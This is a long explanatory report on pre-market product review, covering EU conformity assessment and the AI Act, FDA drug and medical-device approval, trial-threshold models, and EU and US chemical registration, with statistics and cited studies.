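# Pre-market conformity assessment of AI systems and general-purpose AI models

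## What it means to check a product before it is sold

Pre-market review is any check of a product that takes place before its maker may sell or release it. Governments have long required such checks for medicines, aircraft and pesticides, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires them for some AI. The requirements vary widely, even between products sold in the same pharmacy. In the United States, with rare exceptions, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The company must show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use and that it can manufacture the drug to federal quality standards. Dietary supplements need no approval for safety or effectiveness, and many go on sale without anyone notifying the agency.

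The rules that apply to a product depend on its seller's claims as well as its ingredients. According to the FDA's *Facts about Dietary Supplements*, a product that is claimed to treat, diagnose, prevent or cure a disease is generally regulated as a drug. Changing the wording on a label can therefore mean that the product needs clinical trials.

### Four forms of review

Notification is the lightest form. The maker tells an authority what it intends to sell, then waits a set period. A US company must send the FDA a safety notification at least 75 days before selling a supplement that contains certain ingredients new to the market since October 1994. For a new infant formula the period is 90 days, which the FDA uses to review the formula's safety and nutritional adequacy. The FDA can object, but it does not approve formulas, so the manufacturer does not have to wait for a favourable decision.

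Under self-assessment, the maker checks its own product against a law's requirements, compiles technical documentation to support the result, and signs a declaration that the product conforms. In its handbook on product law, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022*, the European Commission considers this enough for products that are simple in design and pose little risk to the public.

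Third-party certification adds an outside examiner. In the EU this is a notified body, a usually private organisation that a member state has designated for the work. The legislator chooses the procedure from a standard set, and the procedure determines what the body examines. The body may examine one specimen, after which the maker only has to show that later units match it. It may verify every unit. Or it may assess the maker's quality system, the procedures by which the company designs, builds and tests its products, in which case the certificate covers the company's way of working more than any particular product. EU law uses the term conformity assessment for any procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements, whether the maker or a notified body does the checking.

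The strictest form is approval, which means nobody may sell the product until a public authority allows it. In the United States, new drugs need approval, and so do most of the riskiest medical devices, such as mechanical heart valves.

This ranking is rough because it reflects who can stop a sale better than it reflects how thorough the check is. An FDA reviewer examining an infant-formula file may well be more thorough than a manufacturer checking its own toaster. A check can also exist without any authority to stop a sale, as when a government imposes a mandatory evaluation, a test that the developer must undergo but whose result does not by itself stop the release. Such a scheme lacks a power to block, which is the legal authority to refuse, delay or reverse a release.

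### The five decisions behind every regime

Anyone designing a pre-market review has to decide which products it covers, who assesses them, what evidence the assessor needs, who makes the final decision, and what happens if that decision is not made in time or the product later changes.

The law can decide which products must be checked before sale according to their risk, as it does for US medical devices, where most makers of tongue depressors and elastic bandages file nothing before sale. It can also decide according to novelty. The engineer and lawyer Peter Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, observed that Congress generally made agencies screen new pesticides, chemicals and power plants in advance, but left old ones in use under general standards. Any such boundary gives makers a reason to classify their products on the side with fewer requirements. For example,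 a new food additive needs FDA approval unless experts generally recognise it as safe, and a manufacturer can reach that conclusion itself without having to tell the agency.

Choosing an assessor involves a trade-off between knowledge and independence. The European Commission notes that the know-how for testing new and complex products often stays inside the manufacturer, and EU law sometimes lets an in-house body do the assessment for that reason. Such a body must be accredited, do only conformity assessment, and stay independent of the people who design, make and sell the product. An external body may have no stake in the product, though under some procedures the manufacturer chooses which body to hire.

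Assessors mostly review evidence rather than produce it. FDA experts, for example, evaluate laboratory, animal and human tests that manufacturers have run. The maker of a high-risk device must give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, while the maker of a moderate-risk device can usually show instead that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Many products cannot be shown to be either safe or dangerous, so the outcome for them depends on who has the burden of proof. An agency that licenses products in advance can refuse one simply because it does not know whether the product is safe, as Huber points out. An agency that sets standards for existing hazards has to prove the danger, and the US Supreme Court held the workplace-safety regulator to that requirement in a 1980 case about benzene, a carcinogenic chemical.

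The effect of a missed deadline depends on the kind of check the law requires. If a product needs approval, it stays off the market until the authority approves it, which delays the company's returns while its patents run down. If the company only has to notify the authority, it can go ahead with the sale when the deadline passes without a response, so the public bears the risk of an understaffed office. Under self-assessment, nobody outside the company makes a decision before the sale.

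Of the decisions designers face, how to handle later changes is the easiest to neglect, because an assessment describes a product as it stood on one day. *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), from the law firm Cooley, sets out the Commission's test for when a modified product counts as new. The modification must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard must have changed or the risk grown; and someone must then supply the product or, under some laws, put it into service. Whoever made the change takes on the duties of an original manufacturer, including a fresh conformity assessment, according to *2022 Blue Guide the updated EU product rules*, from the law firm CMS. The AI Act has a similar rule for a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the initial assessment did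 not foresee or plan, and that affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. Because this definition excludes planned changes, a provider that describes its future software updates in the first assessment may avoid a second one.

### Why check first, and what the alternatives are

The first economic reason to check a product before it is sold is that buyers cannot see some of its defects. Natural Medicines, in *Are dietary supplements regulated*, reports that many supplements have contained undeclared drugs, including sildenafil, the active ingredient of Viagra. Customers cannot detect these drugs by reading the label. The FDA can remove such a product only after confirming that it is mislabelled, and by then people have already taken it.

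Acting late is worse when harm is hard to undo. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) models an activity whose side effects become clearer only after it begins, when reversing it is already expensive. The expense of reversal is a reason to check carefully beforehand, but even a careful check will miss information that emerges only with use.

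*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models the remaining argument, which concerns the supply of evidence. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, nobody knows which, and *q* is the current probability that it is good. Tests before launch cost money and move *q* up or down, and experience after launch moves it further. A planner who counted everyone's gains and losses would abandon the product if *q* fell to a low value *s*, launch it once *q* reached a high value *S*, and withdraw it if *q* later fell to *z*. The firm earns the same amount whether the product is good or bad, so no test result could change what it wants to do. Since testing would only add to its costs, an unregulated firm launches at once and never withdraws the product.

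That conclusion follows from the assumption about earnings. A firm that expects to lose its customers after an accident has some reason to test its products even if no one requires it to, so the argument for compulsory review is weaker in markets where buyers quickly learn which firm harmed them.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it happens, is the oldest alternative to checking a product before it is sold. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for choosing between liability and safety rules: whether the private party or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm it might cause, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability suits a well-informed maker that can pay for the harm and whose victims can be identified, but not a small company whose product could injure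 thousands of people decades later in ways that can't be traced to it. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both is generally better than using either alone.

Disclosure duties make the seller supply the facts and leave the decision to the buyer. The FDA does not approve food labels before sale, but it requires most foods to carry a label with serving size and nutrient content, and the statements on the label must be true. Disclosure helps when buyers can act on the information, but fails when the seller lies or does not know the facts. Surveillance with recall goes further, because the authority inspects factories, collects injury reports and gets bad products back. A manufacturer of infant formula, for example, must recall any adulterated batch that presents a risk to health. Recall works only if someone can still reach the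 product, which is easy to arrange for tins of formula but much harder for software that strangers have copied.

Real regimes mix liability with approval before sale. Henry and colleagues explain the mix by how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If the firm captures all the benefit, full liability for the harm a bad product does aligns its interests with society's, and no other rule is needed. If much of the benefit goes to others, full liability leads the firm to give up on testing and withdraw products too early. For such products, the best policy in their model is to drop liability and require approval, with thresholds more lenient than those a planner acting for society would use itself. They find that practice roughly matches the model. Ordinary consumer products face little prior approval and a lot of liability, drugs face clinical trials and rarely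 liability, and aircraft lie in between. This illustrates the model more than it tests it, because the comparison covers only three sectors and they rank the spillovers by their own judgement.

Review before sale can also keep useful products off the market without the people it protects noticing. Huber imagines a perfectly safe pesticide that would earn $19 million but needs $20 million of tests. Its maker never applies for approval, and farmers never learn that they could have had it. Because the expense of a review is largely fixed, review favours products with large markets over those with small ones. Screening also applies to new products while old ones stay in use, so it can prolong an old hazard by keeping out a safer replacement. Huber argues from cases and does not count the products lost, so his essay does not show how large the effect is. His last objection, and the hardest to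 design around, is that the earlier a regulator intervenes, the less anyone knows about a product's dangers or benefits.

### Requirements, standards and the CE mark

European product law tries to keep these costs down by making prior approval the exception. Until the 1980s legislators wrote the technical details of each product into law, which was slow because every member state had to agree. The Council of the European Communities, in *A new approach to technical harmonization and standards* (1985), replaced that method with what is now called the New Approach. The law states only essential requirements, for example that a machine must not endanger its user, and standards organisations write the technical details. Following their standards is voluntary, but authorities must presume that a product made to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, meets the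 corresponding requirements. A maker who chooses another solution has to prove that it meets the requirements, and under the 1985 text needed an independent body to attest to this. Member states generally may not impose their own checks before sale, but they spot-check products on the market and can withdraw a dangerous one even if it has a valid certificate.

The CE mark is the visible result of conformity assessment. By affixing it, the manufacturer declares, on its sole responsibility, that the product meets all the EU requirements that provide for the mark. The mark does not mean that an authority has approved the product or that the product was made in Europe. A four-digit number beside the mark identifies a notified body that took part in the production phase. If there is no number, a notified body may still have examined the design, or there may have been no outside examination. According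 to the European Commission, the arrangement is suitable only where products are similar enough to share essential requirements and where their hazards lend themselves to standardisation.

### Models, systems and intended purpose

The AI Act uses the same procedures, but applies them to products that are less self-contained than machines. It has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the Act's text with the July 2026 changes. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is the product people use, which combines a model with an interface, instructions, data sources and whatever else it needs to do a job. Suppose a company trains a language model. A bank puts it behind a customer-service chat window, a recruitment firm builds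 it into software that ranks job applicants, and a hospital supplier uses it to summarise patients' notes. The three systems share a model, but each can fail in its own way. An assessor would want to know whether the recruitment software ranks equally qualified applicants alike, and might check how often the hospital software leaves an allergy out of a summary.

The assessor needs to know a system's intended purpose to decide which of these questions to ask. The AI Act defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is the company that places the system on the market under its own name. The Act also defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The provider therefore in effect decides what its system is assessed against, which gives it an incentive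 to describe the purpose narrowly. Product law partly addresses this problem. The European Commission expects manufacturers to consider how an average user would reasonably use the product, though they need not assume that users will ignore the lawful conditions of use. The AI Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes misuse that arises when a system interacts with other AI systems.

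A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The Act defines conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems, which are classed as high-risk because of their use or the product they are part of. A general-purpose model itself therefore never undergoes a conformity assessment in the Act's sense, and the company that trained it has separate duties.

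## How drugs and chemicals are cleared for sale

A new medicine needs the FDA's approval before it can be sold in the United States. The European Union requires much less of a company with a new industrial chemical. The company files a set of data and may start selling if the authority raises no objection within three weeks. Both procedures produce extensive test results, but they give buyers very different levels of assurance.

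### The route of a new drug

A drug company begins with laboratory and animal studies. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human tests, which it may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Congress gave the FDA control over human testing in 1962. Until then, a company could hand out an unapproved drug for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* gives the example of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Although the FDA had not approved it, about 1,200 American doctors received over 2.5 million tablets, and some 20,000 patients took the drug. Ten babies had deformities after their mothers took these tablets early in pregnancy.

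Human testing usually has three phases. In phase 1, some 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can learn how the body handles it and which doses are tolerable. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to up to several hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The trials that provide the main evidence for the later application are called pivotal trials.

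Most drugs fail during clinical trials. The FDA estimates that about 70% move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25–30% from phase 3, so roughly 6% of those that start get through all three. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, gives a similar figure from an older survey of 15 large companies. Of the drugs these companies proposed to test in people between 1963 and 1967, 7.1% had won approval by April 1974. Companies abandon most of the failures themselves, so a count of the FDA's refusals would greatly understate how many drugs its requirements filter out.

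A company whose trials succeed submits a new drug application with the trial data, manufacturing details and a proposed label. These applications grew quickly as the requirements expanded. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis filed 27 pages for a product in 1938 and just over 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. Its doctors, statisticians and chemists then examine the evidence, and inspectors may visit the factory and the trial sites. The agency aims to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, but no law requires it to meet these goals, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

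In difficult cases the FDA may consult an advisory committee of outside experts, whose vote does not bind it. One official quoted by Seidman described such advice as a way of "broadening responsibility". In *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, the economist Grabowski favours committees because outsiders with secure careers have less reason to be overcautious than FDA officials. An official who approves a harmful drug is heavily penalised, while other people bear the consequences of a delay.

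The agency then either approves the drug for stated uses or sends a letter listing the deficiencies, which the company can try to fix. The company still has duties after approval, because trials of a few thousand people miss rare side effects. It must report serious unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning of them. The FDA can order further studies, change the label, restrict distribution or withdraw approval.

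### One pivotal trial or two

For decades the FDA normally expected two pivotal trials before approving a drug, but its default is now one, supported by confirmatory evidence. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change that February in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. At the time, Makary headed the agency and Prasad headed its centre for vaccines and other biological products. The confirmatory evidence may come from laboratory work on how the drug acts, from animals, from a related disease or from similar drugs. The agency may still ask for a second trial if the drug's mechanism is vague or if the first trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome or had some other weakness.

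Gibson Dunn explains in *One and Done* (2026) that the law has allowed approval on a single trial since 1997, so from then on the two-trial rule was agency practice rather than a legal requirement. That practice had already loosened by 2020, when more than half of the 49 new medicines reached the market with one pivotal trial (BioPharma Dive, 2026). AJMC (2026) expects the new default to matter mostly for common diseases, since drugs for cancer and rare diseases often had a single trial already. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior officials expressed concern about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

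Requiring two trials reduces the chance that a drug that does nothing will appear to work. By convention, that chance is 2.5% in one trial, or 250 in 10,000. For two independent trials it is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary accept this, but argue that biologists now understand drugs well enough for other evidence to replace the second trial, which can cost $30 million to $150 million. They also expect reviewers to examine a single trial more closely.

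Their argument is strong for a drug like the leukaemia treatment imatinib, whose mechanism was well understood and whose effect showed up in national death rates. It is weaker for drugs in general, because many that fail in phase 3 also had a plausible mechanism and encouraging early results. This kind of evidence is therefore less useful than another trial for identifying useless drugs.

Requiring a second trial costs money and keeps some working drugs off the market. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach phase 3, half of them work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. Requiring one trial lets through 450 working drugs and 12 or 13 useless ones. Requiring two lets through 405 working drugs and, on average, less than one useless one, so the second trial keeps out about 12 useless drugs and 45 working ones.

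### Choosing between two errors

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, worked out the best balance for 25 leading causes of death in the United States. Their model has these quantities:

- α is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, and β is the chance that a working drug fails it.
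- *c*₁ is the harm per patient from the side effects of a useless drug.
- *c*₂ is the harm per patient from going without a working drug.

Harm runs from 0, meaning no loss of health, to 1, meaning death. If a new drug is as likely to work as not, the expected harm per patient after the trial is

½ × *c*₁ × α + ½ × *c*₂ × β.

The model also counts harm during the trial, when some patients take a useless drug and everyone else waits for a working one. The number of patients to enrol depends on this harm.

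A drug passes if its measured advantage, divided by the statistical uncertainty in that measurement, exceeds a threshold λ. For a useless drug this ratio averages zero. For a working drug it averages some number *d*, which grows with the size of the trial. For a trial of given size, the threshold that minimises expected harm is

λ = *d*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*d*.

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the threshold is halfway between the two averages. The threshold is lower when the disease is deadlier and higher when the side effects are worse.

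Montazerhodjat and Lo used US health data from 2010 to set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every disease. They set *c*₂ at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, for which patients already had good treatments. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *d* about 2.83. Since *c*₂ is about ten times *c*₁, the formula gives a threshold of roughly 0.6, which a useless drug would pass 28% of the time. For prostate cancer, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group and *d* is about 4.34. The threshold is about 2.25, which a useless drug would pass 1.2% of the time. At the conventional threshold of 1.96, a useless drug would pass 2.5% of the time.

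The table applies the expected-harm formula to trials of these sizes.

| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs that pass, at the best threshold | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Working drugs that fail, at the best threshold | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Working drugs that fail, at the 2.5% threshold | 19% | 0.9% |
| Expected harm per patient, at the best threshold | 0.014 | 0.0009 |
| Expected harm per patient, at the 2.5% threshold | 0.069 | 0.0011 |

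The conventional threshold makes expected harm almost five times as high for pancreatic cancer, but only about a quarter higher for prostate cancer. The published version of the analysis, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives the best error rates as 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

The 28% figure depends heavily on the assumption that half of all candidate drugs work. If only three in ten did, roughly the share that the FDA says get through phase 3, the same formula would give about 18% for a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size. If one in ten did, it would give between 8% and 9%. The model also assumes a fixed supply of candidates, but if an ineffective drug had more than a one-in-four chance of approval, companies would have good reason to put more ineffective drugs into trials. The analysis therefore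 makes a convincing case that the threshold should vary with the disease, but a much weaker case for any particular threshold.

### What the 1962 law cost

The 1962 amendments to US drug law made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure whether consumers gained from them. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 from 1963 to 1970.

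To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948–62. It related the number of new drugs to the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was 25 lower, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

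Peltzman then estimated that buyers would have been willing to pay $300–400 million a year more for the missing drugs than they would have had to pay, and he counted this difference as a loss. Weaker price competition cost them about another $50 million. Savings on ineffective drugs offset roughly $100 million of these losses, on assumptions he considered generous to the law. The net effect resembled a tax of 5–10% on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year. These estimates leave out safety, which he covered in a longer study.

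His conclusion holds only if the law caused the decline and most of the lost drugs were worth having. Grabowski and colleagues object that he attributes to the law everything his model does not explain. Researchers might have used up the easier discoveries, as the FDA argued. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law, and better science might have led firms to run more safety tests.

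Their own study uses Britain as a comparison, because these other causes should have operated there too. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. After allowing for the British trend, they estimate that the amendments multiplied the cost of developing a new drug by 2.3. They had only two years of British data from before 1962, so the British baseline is unreliable. The estimate may also be too low, because British firms developed drugs for the American market too, and the US law therefore probably caused part of the British decline.

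The evidence on the quality of the lost drugs is weaker. In the American Medical Association ratings that Peltzman used, 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 were either of doubtful value or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share of poor drugs had halved, but he discounted the change because a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. That is a weak reason to conclude that the law did not screen out poor drugs. By these ratings, the number of new drugs per year fell by about three quarters for poor drugs and a little over two fifths for effective ones. The law may well have screened out poor drugs disproportionately, though effective drugs still made up most of the loss.

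Seidman recounts that the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the individual drugs available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 and found that the United States lagged well behind. This drug-by-drug comparison persuaded FDA officials more than Peltzman's economics had. The agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972, and staff told Seidman that one very suspicious reviewer had been able to block them. In 1974 a senior official retracted the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing of value.

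Peltzman named two heart drugs to a Senate committee as available only in Britain, but the maker of one, practolol, withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s because they had damaged some patients' eyes. A drug lag keeps out harmful drugs along with useful ones. Political pressure, however, mostly discourages approval. The FDA's commissioner complained at the time that he could not find any congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug.

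Later evidence has not settled the matter, but it points to a harm from delay that Peltzman did not count. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that people waiting for an approved treatment turn to unapproved ones outside the FDA's control, which may be unsafe or useless. He also finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. A pandemic is an extreme case, though, because each month of delay does far more harm than it would for an ordinary drug.

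### Faster reviews and provisional approvals

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for finishing its reviews. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues at Harvard found that drugs approved shortly before a target date were more likely to have safety problems later than other approved drugs.

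The FDA disputed the result. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among these drugs, but too few to rule out chance. The researchers rechecked their data and stood by the finding. Their comparison cannot fully separate the effects of rushed reviews from those of difficult cases, because a drug that raises hard questions is also more likely to be under review until the last weeks before the deadline. The comparison still suggests that a deadline can affect the quality of decisions made close to it, even if the average review is fast enough.

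Accelerated approval saves time by changing the evidence required before a drug goes on sale. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease if it improves a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a longer or better life. The company must then confirm the benefit while the drug is on sale.

Sometimes no later trial confirms that a drug works. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. Results from a larger trial showed in 2019 that it did not work, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, writing in *JAMA* in 2024, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown that 20 of them helped patients live longer or better. The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, at least nine of them without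 such evidence.

A drug with an unconfirmed benefit may still work, and some patients with no other treatment will reasonably accept the risk. But once the drug is on sale, its maker has less to gain from finishing the confirmatory trial, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

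### Registering a chemical in the EU

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Companies must submit more data for higher tonnages, because tonnage is a rough measure of how much of the substance people and wildlife will be exposed to.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main data required, in addition to the rows above |
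|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties, skin irritation, laboratory tests for genetic damage, short-term effects on water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day animal study, a screening test for effects on reproduction, a safety assessment by the company |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day animal study, effects on unborn animals, long-term effects on water life |
| Over 1,000 | Further studies of reproduction and development, sometimes a cancer study |

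For the costlier animal studies in the upper two tonnage bands, the company first submits a proposal and waits for ECHA's agreement. It can therefore register and sell a substance before those studies are done. Tonnage is also a poor guide to danger for substances that are very toxic in small amounts.

After a company submits its file, ECHA has three weeks to do a completeness check, which verifies that every required part is there and that the company has paid the fee. The law expressly excludes from this check any judgement of whether the data are adequate. If the company hears nothing to the contrary within three weeks, it may start production or import.

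ECHA checks the quality of the data later, in a stage called evaluation, and only for some files. By the end of 2024 it had checked 15,500 registrations, 23% of the total, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). For substances above 100 tonnes a year, the share was 34%. A year later the overall share had risen to 23.5%, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*.

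Many of the files ECHA has checked were deficient. In 2016 it made 183 new checks and sent 168 requests for missing information, a failure rate of roughly 91% according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2017 it asked for more data in 151 of 222 cases, or 68%, according to the Food Packaging Forum, a research organisation. The missing data often concerned the most serious hazards, such as genetic damage and harm to unborn children.

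These rates do not represent all registrations, because ECHA mostly checks substances it already has concerns about. A study by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and Federal Environment Agency is a better guide to high-volume chemicals as a group. It found that only 31% of them had compliant registrations, the Food Packaging Forum reports. Most companies supply adequate data once ECHA asks, but the substances generally stay on sale in the meantime. The files have improved, according to EU Transition Pathways' summary of ECHA's latest five-year review.

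Authorisation shifts the burden of proof to the company, as drug approval does, for a small number of substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. Once the EU puts a substance on the authorisation list and a cut-off date has passed, nobody may use it without permission from the European Commission. An applicant must show that it controls the risk adequately or, failing that, that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

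### What happens when the authority says nothing

The United States chose a different procedure for new chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making one. The company must submit what it already knows about the chemical, but the law does not require a minimum set of tests. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data.

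Until 2016, a company could go ahead with a new chemical if the EPA did not act within 90 days, which the agency could extend to 180. To demand tests, the EPA generally had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large amounts would reach people or the environment. Without tests, the agency often had little evidence of risk, so companies had a reason not to test their chemicals.

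In 2016, Congress began requiring the EPA to make a finding on every notice. The company may proceed without restrictions only if the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. If the EPA has too little information to judge the risk, it must issue an order that limits or forbids the chemical's production or use as far as needed to protect against such a risk. If the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but it must still make the finding, and the company must wait for it.

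| Review | What the company must provide | If the authority does not act in time |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938–62 | Evidence of safety | Sale may begin after 60 days, or up to 180 if the FDA extends the period |
| US drugs since 1962 | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | The drug stays off the market |
| REACH registration | Data set by tonnage | Sale may begin after three weeks |
| REACH authorisation | Proof of adequate control, or of benefits that outweigh the risk | Use may continue if the company applied in time |
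| US chemicals, 1976–2016 | What it already knew | Production may begin after 90 days, or up to 180 if the EPA extends the period |
| US chemicals since 2016 | What it already knows, plus any tests the EPA orders | Production must wait |

Before a chemical is sold, REACH requires ECHA only to check that the company's registration file is complete. ECHA has three weeks to do this, which is far too little time to judge whether the chemical is safe. Even a faultless registration therefore means only that the company has supplied the required information, whereas a drug approval includes a finding by the authorities that the drug is safe.

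A strict standard of evidence can fail to protect the public if applications take effect whenever the regulator misses a deadline. American law required evidence of safety when thalidomide's manufacturer applied to sell it in 1960, but the application would take effect automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60-day period. If she had missed the deadline, the company could have begun selling thalidomide without any official having judged it safe.

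## How medical devices are cleared, and how outside assessors can fail

Most new medical devices reach patients without the human trials that a new drug needs before it goes on sale. Medical devices include bandages, blood tests, pacemakers and software that analyzes X-rays. The evidence needed for a pacemaker would be excessive for a bandage, so American and European law both sort devices into risk classes. The class largely determines who examines a device and what they examine.

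### The American routes

US law has divided medical devices into three classes since 1976. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need no filing. Most class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, need 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The maker names an earlier device, the predicate, and the FDA decides whether the new one is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the FDA considers whether the difference raises new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. If it does, the FDA denies clearance. Otherwise the maker has to show, usually with laboratory tests, that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

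A device with no suitable predicate falls into class III by default, even if it poses little risk. De Novo classification lets the FDA move such a device to class I or II if it decides that general rules, plus requirements written for that type of device, would control the risk. Competitors can then use the device as a predicate.

Other class III devices, such as heart valves, need premarket approval (PMA), which normally requires a clinical trial.

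The table shows the applications the FDA received between October 2024 and September 2025 and their status in June 2026, as reported in its *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026).

| Route | Received | Outcome by June 2026 | Average days to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 3,966 | 3,234 equivalent, 143 not equivalent | 141 |
| De Novo | 68 | 28 granted, 7 declined | 278 |
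| PMA, including major supplements | 88 | 73 decided | See below |

The FDA found equivalence in 95.8% of the 510(k) applications it decided. Companies withdrew another 229 and the agency deleted 157, so about 86% of all closed applications ended in clearance. The FDA used 76 days of the 141-day wait, and companies spent about 65 answering its questions, so hiring more reviewers would shorten only part of the wait.

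The 23 original PMAs approved in the first half of 2026 took an average of 599 days, up from 402 the year before (MedTech Dive, 2026). A few very slow cases account for much of the rise. 510(k) clearances in the same half-year averaged 156 days. Draft goals for 2028 to 2032 would bring 510(k) decisions down to 112 days by the end of that period (MedTech Dive, 2026).

### The European routes

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of a class I device assesses it alone and applies the CE mark, with exceptions such as sterile products. For the higher classes, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body. The body audits the maker's quality system and reads the technical files for a sample of class IIa and IIb devices and for every class III device. For class III implants, the body must also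 submit its assessment of the clinical evidence to an expert panel, whose opinion is not binding.

Even for a class III device, the certificate doesn't show that anyone outside the company has tested the units that patients receive.

### What recalls reveal about each route

Recall statistics are easy to misread when used to test these routes. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review from 2012, describes a study by Zuckerman and colleagues of 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009, all involving a reasonable chance of serious harm or death. In 80 of them (71%), the device had come through the 510(k) route. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) examined 28,556 devices in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* and found that 510(k) devices made up 97% of those recalled.

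These shares mostly reflect how many devices go through each route. In 2025 the FDA authorised 3,238 devices through 510(k) and 41 through original PMAs, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL, so 510(k) devices would dominate the recalls even if both groups were equally reliable. Dubin and colleagues compared rates instead, and found that PMA devices had 2.7 times the rate of recall and 7.3 times the rate of high-risk recall. This doesn't mean that PMA review is worse, because the stricter route handles more dangerous products, and a fault in a heart valve is more likely to lead to a serious recall than a fault in a wheelchair. A fair test would send similar devices through different routes, which neither study could do.

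The FDA cleared some class III devices through the lighter 510(k) route. Zuckerman's study of 80 devices included 13 of them, and government auditors counted 228 cleared this way between 2003 and 2007. These cases are better evidence of a gap in the system than the overall percentages, though a small trial might have missed the faults anyway.

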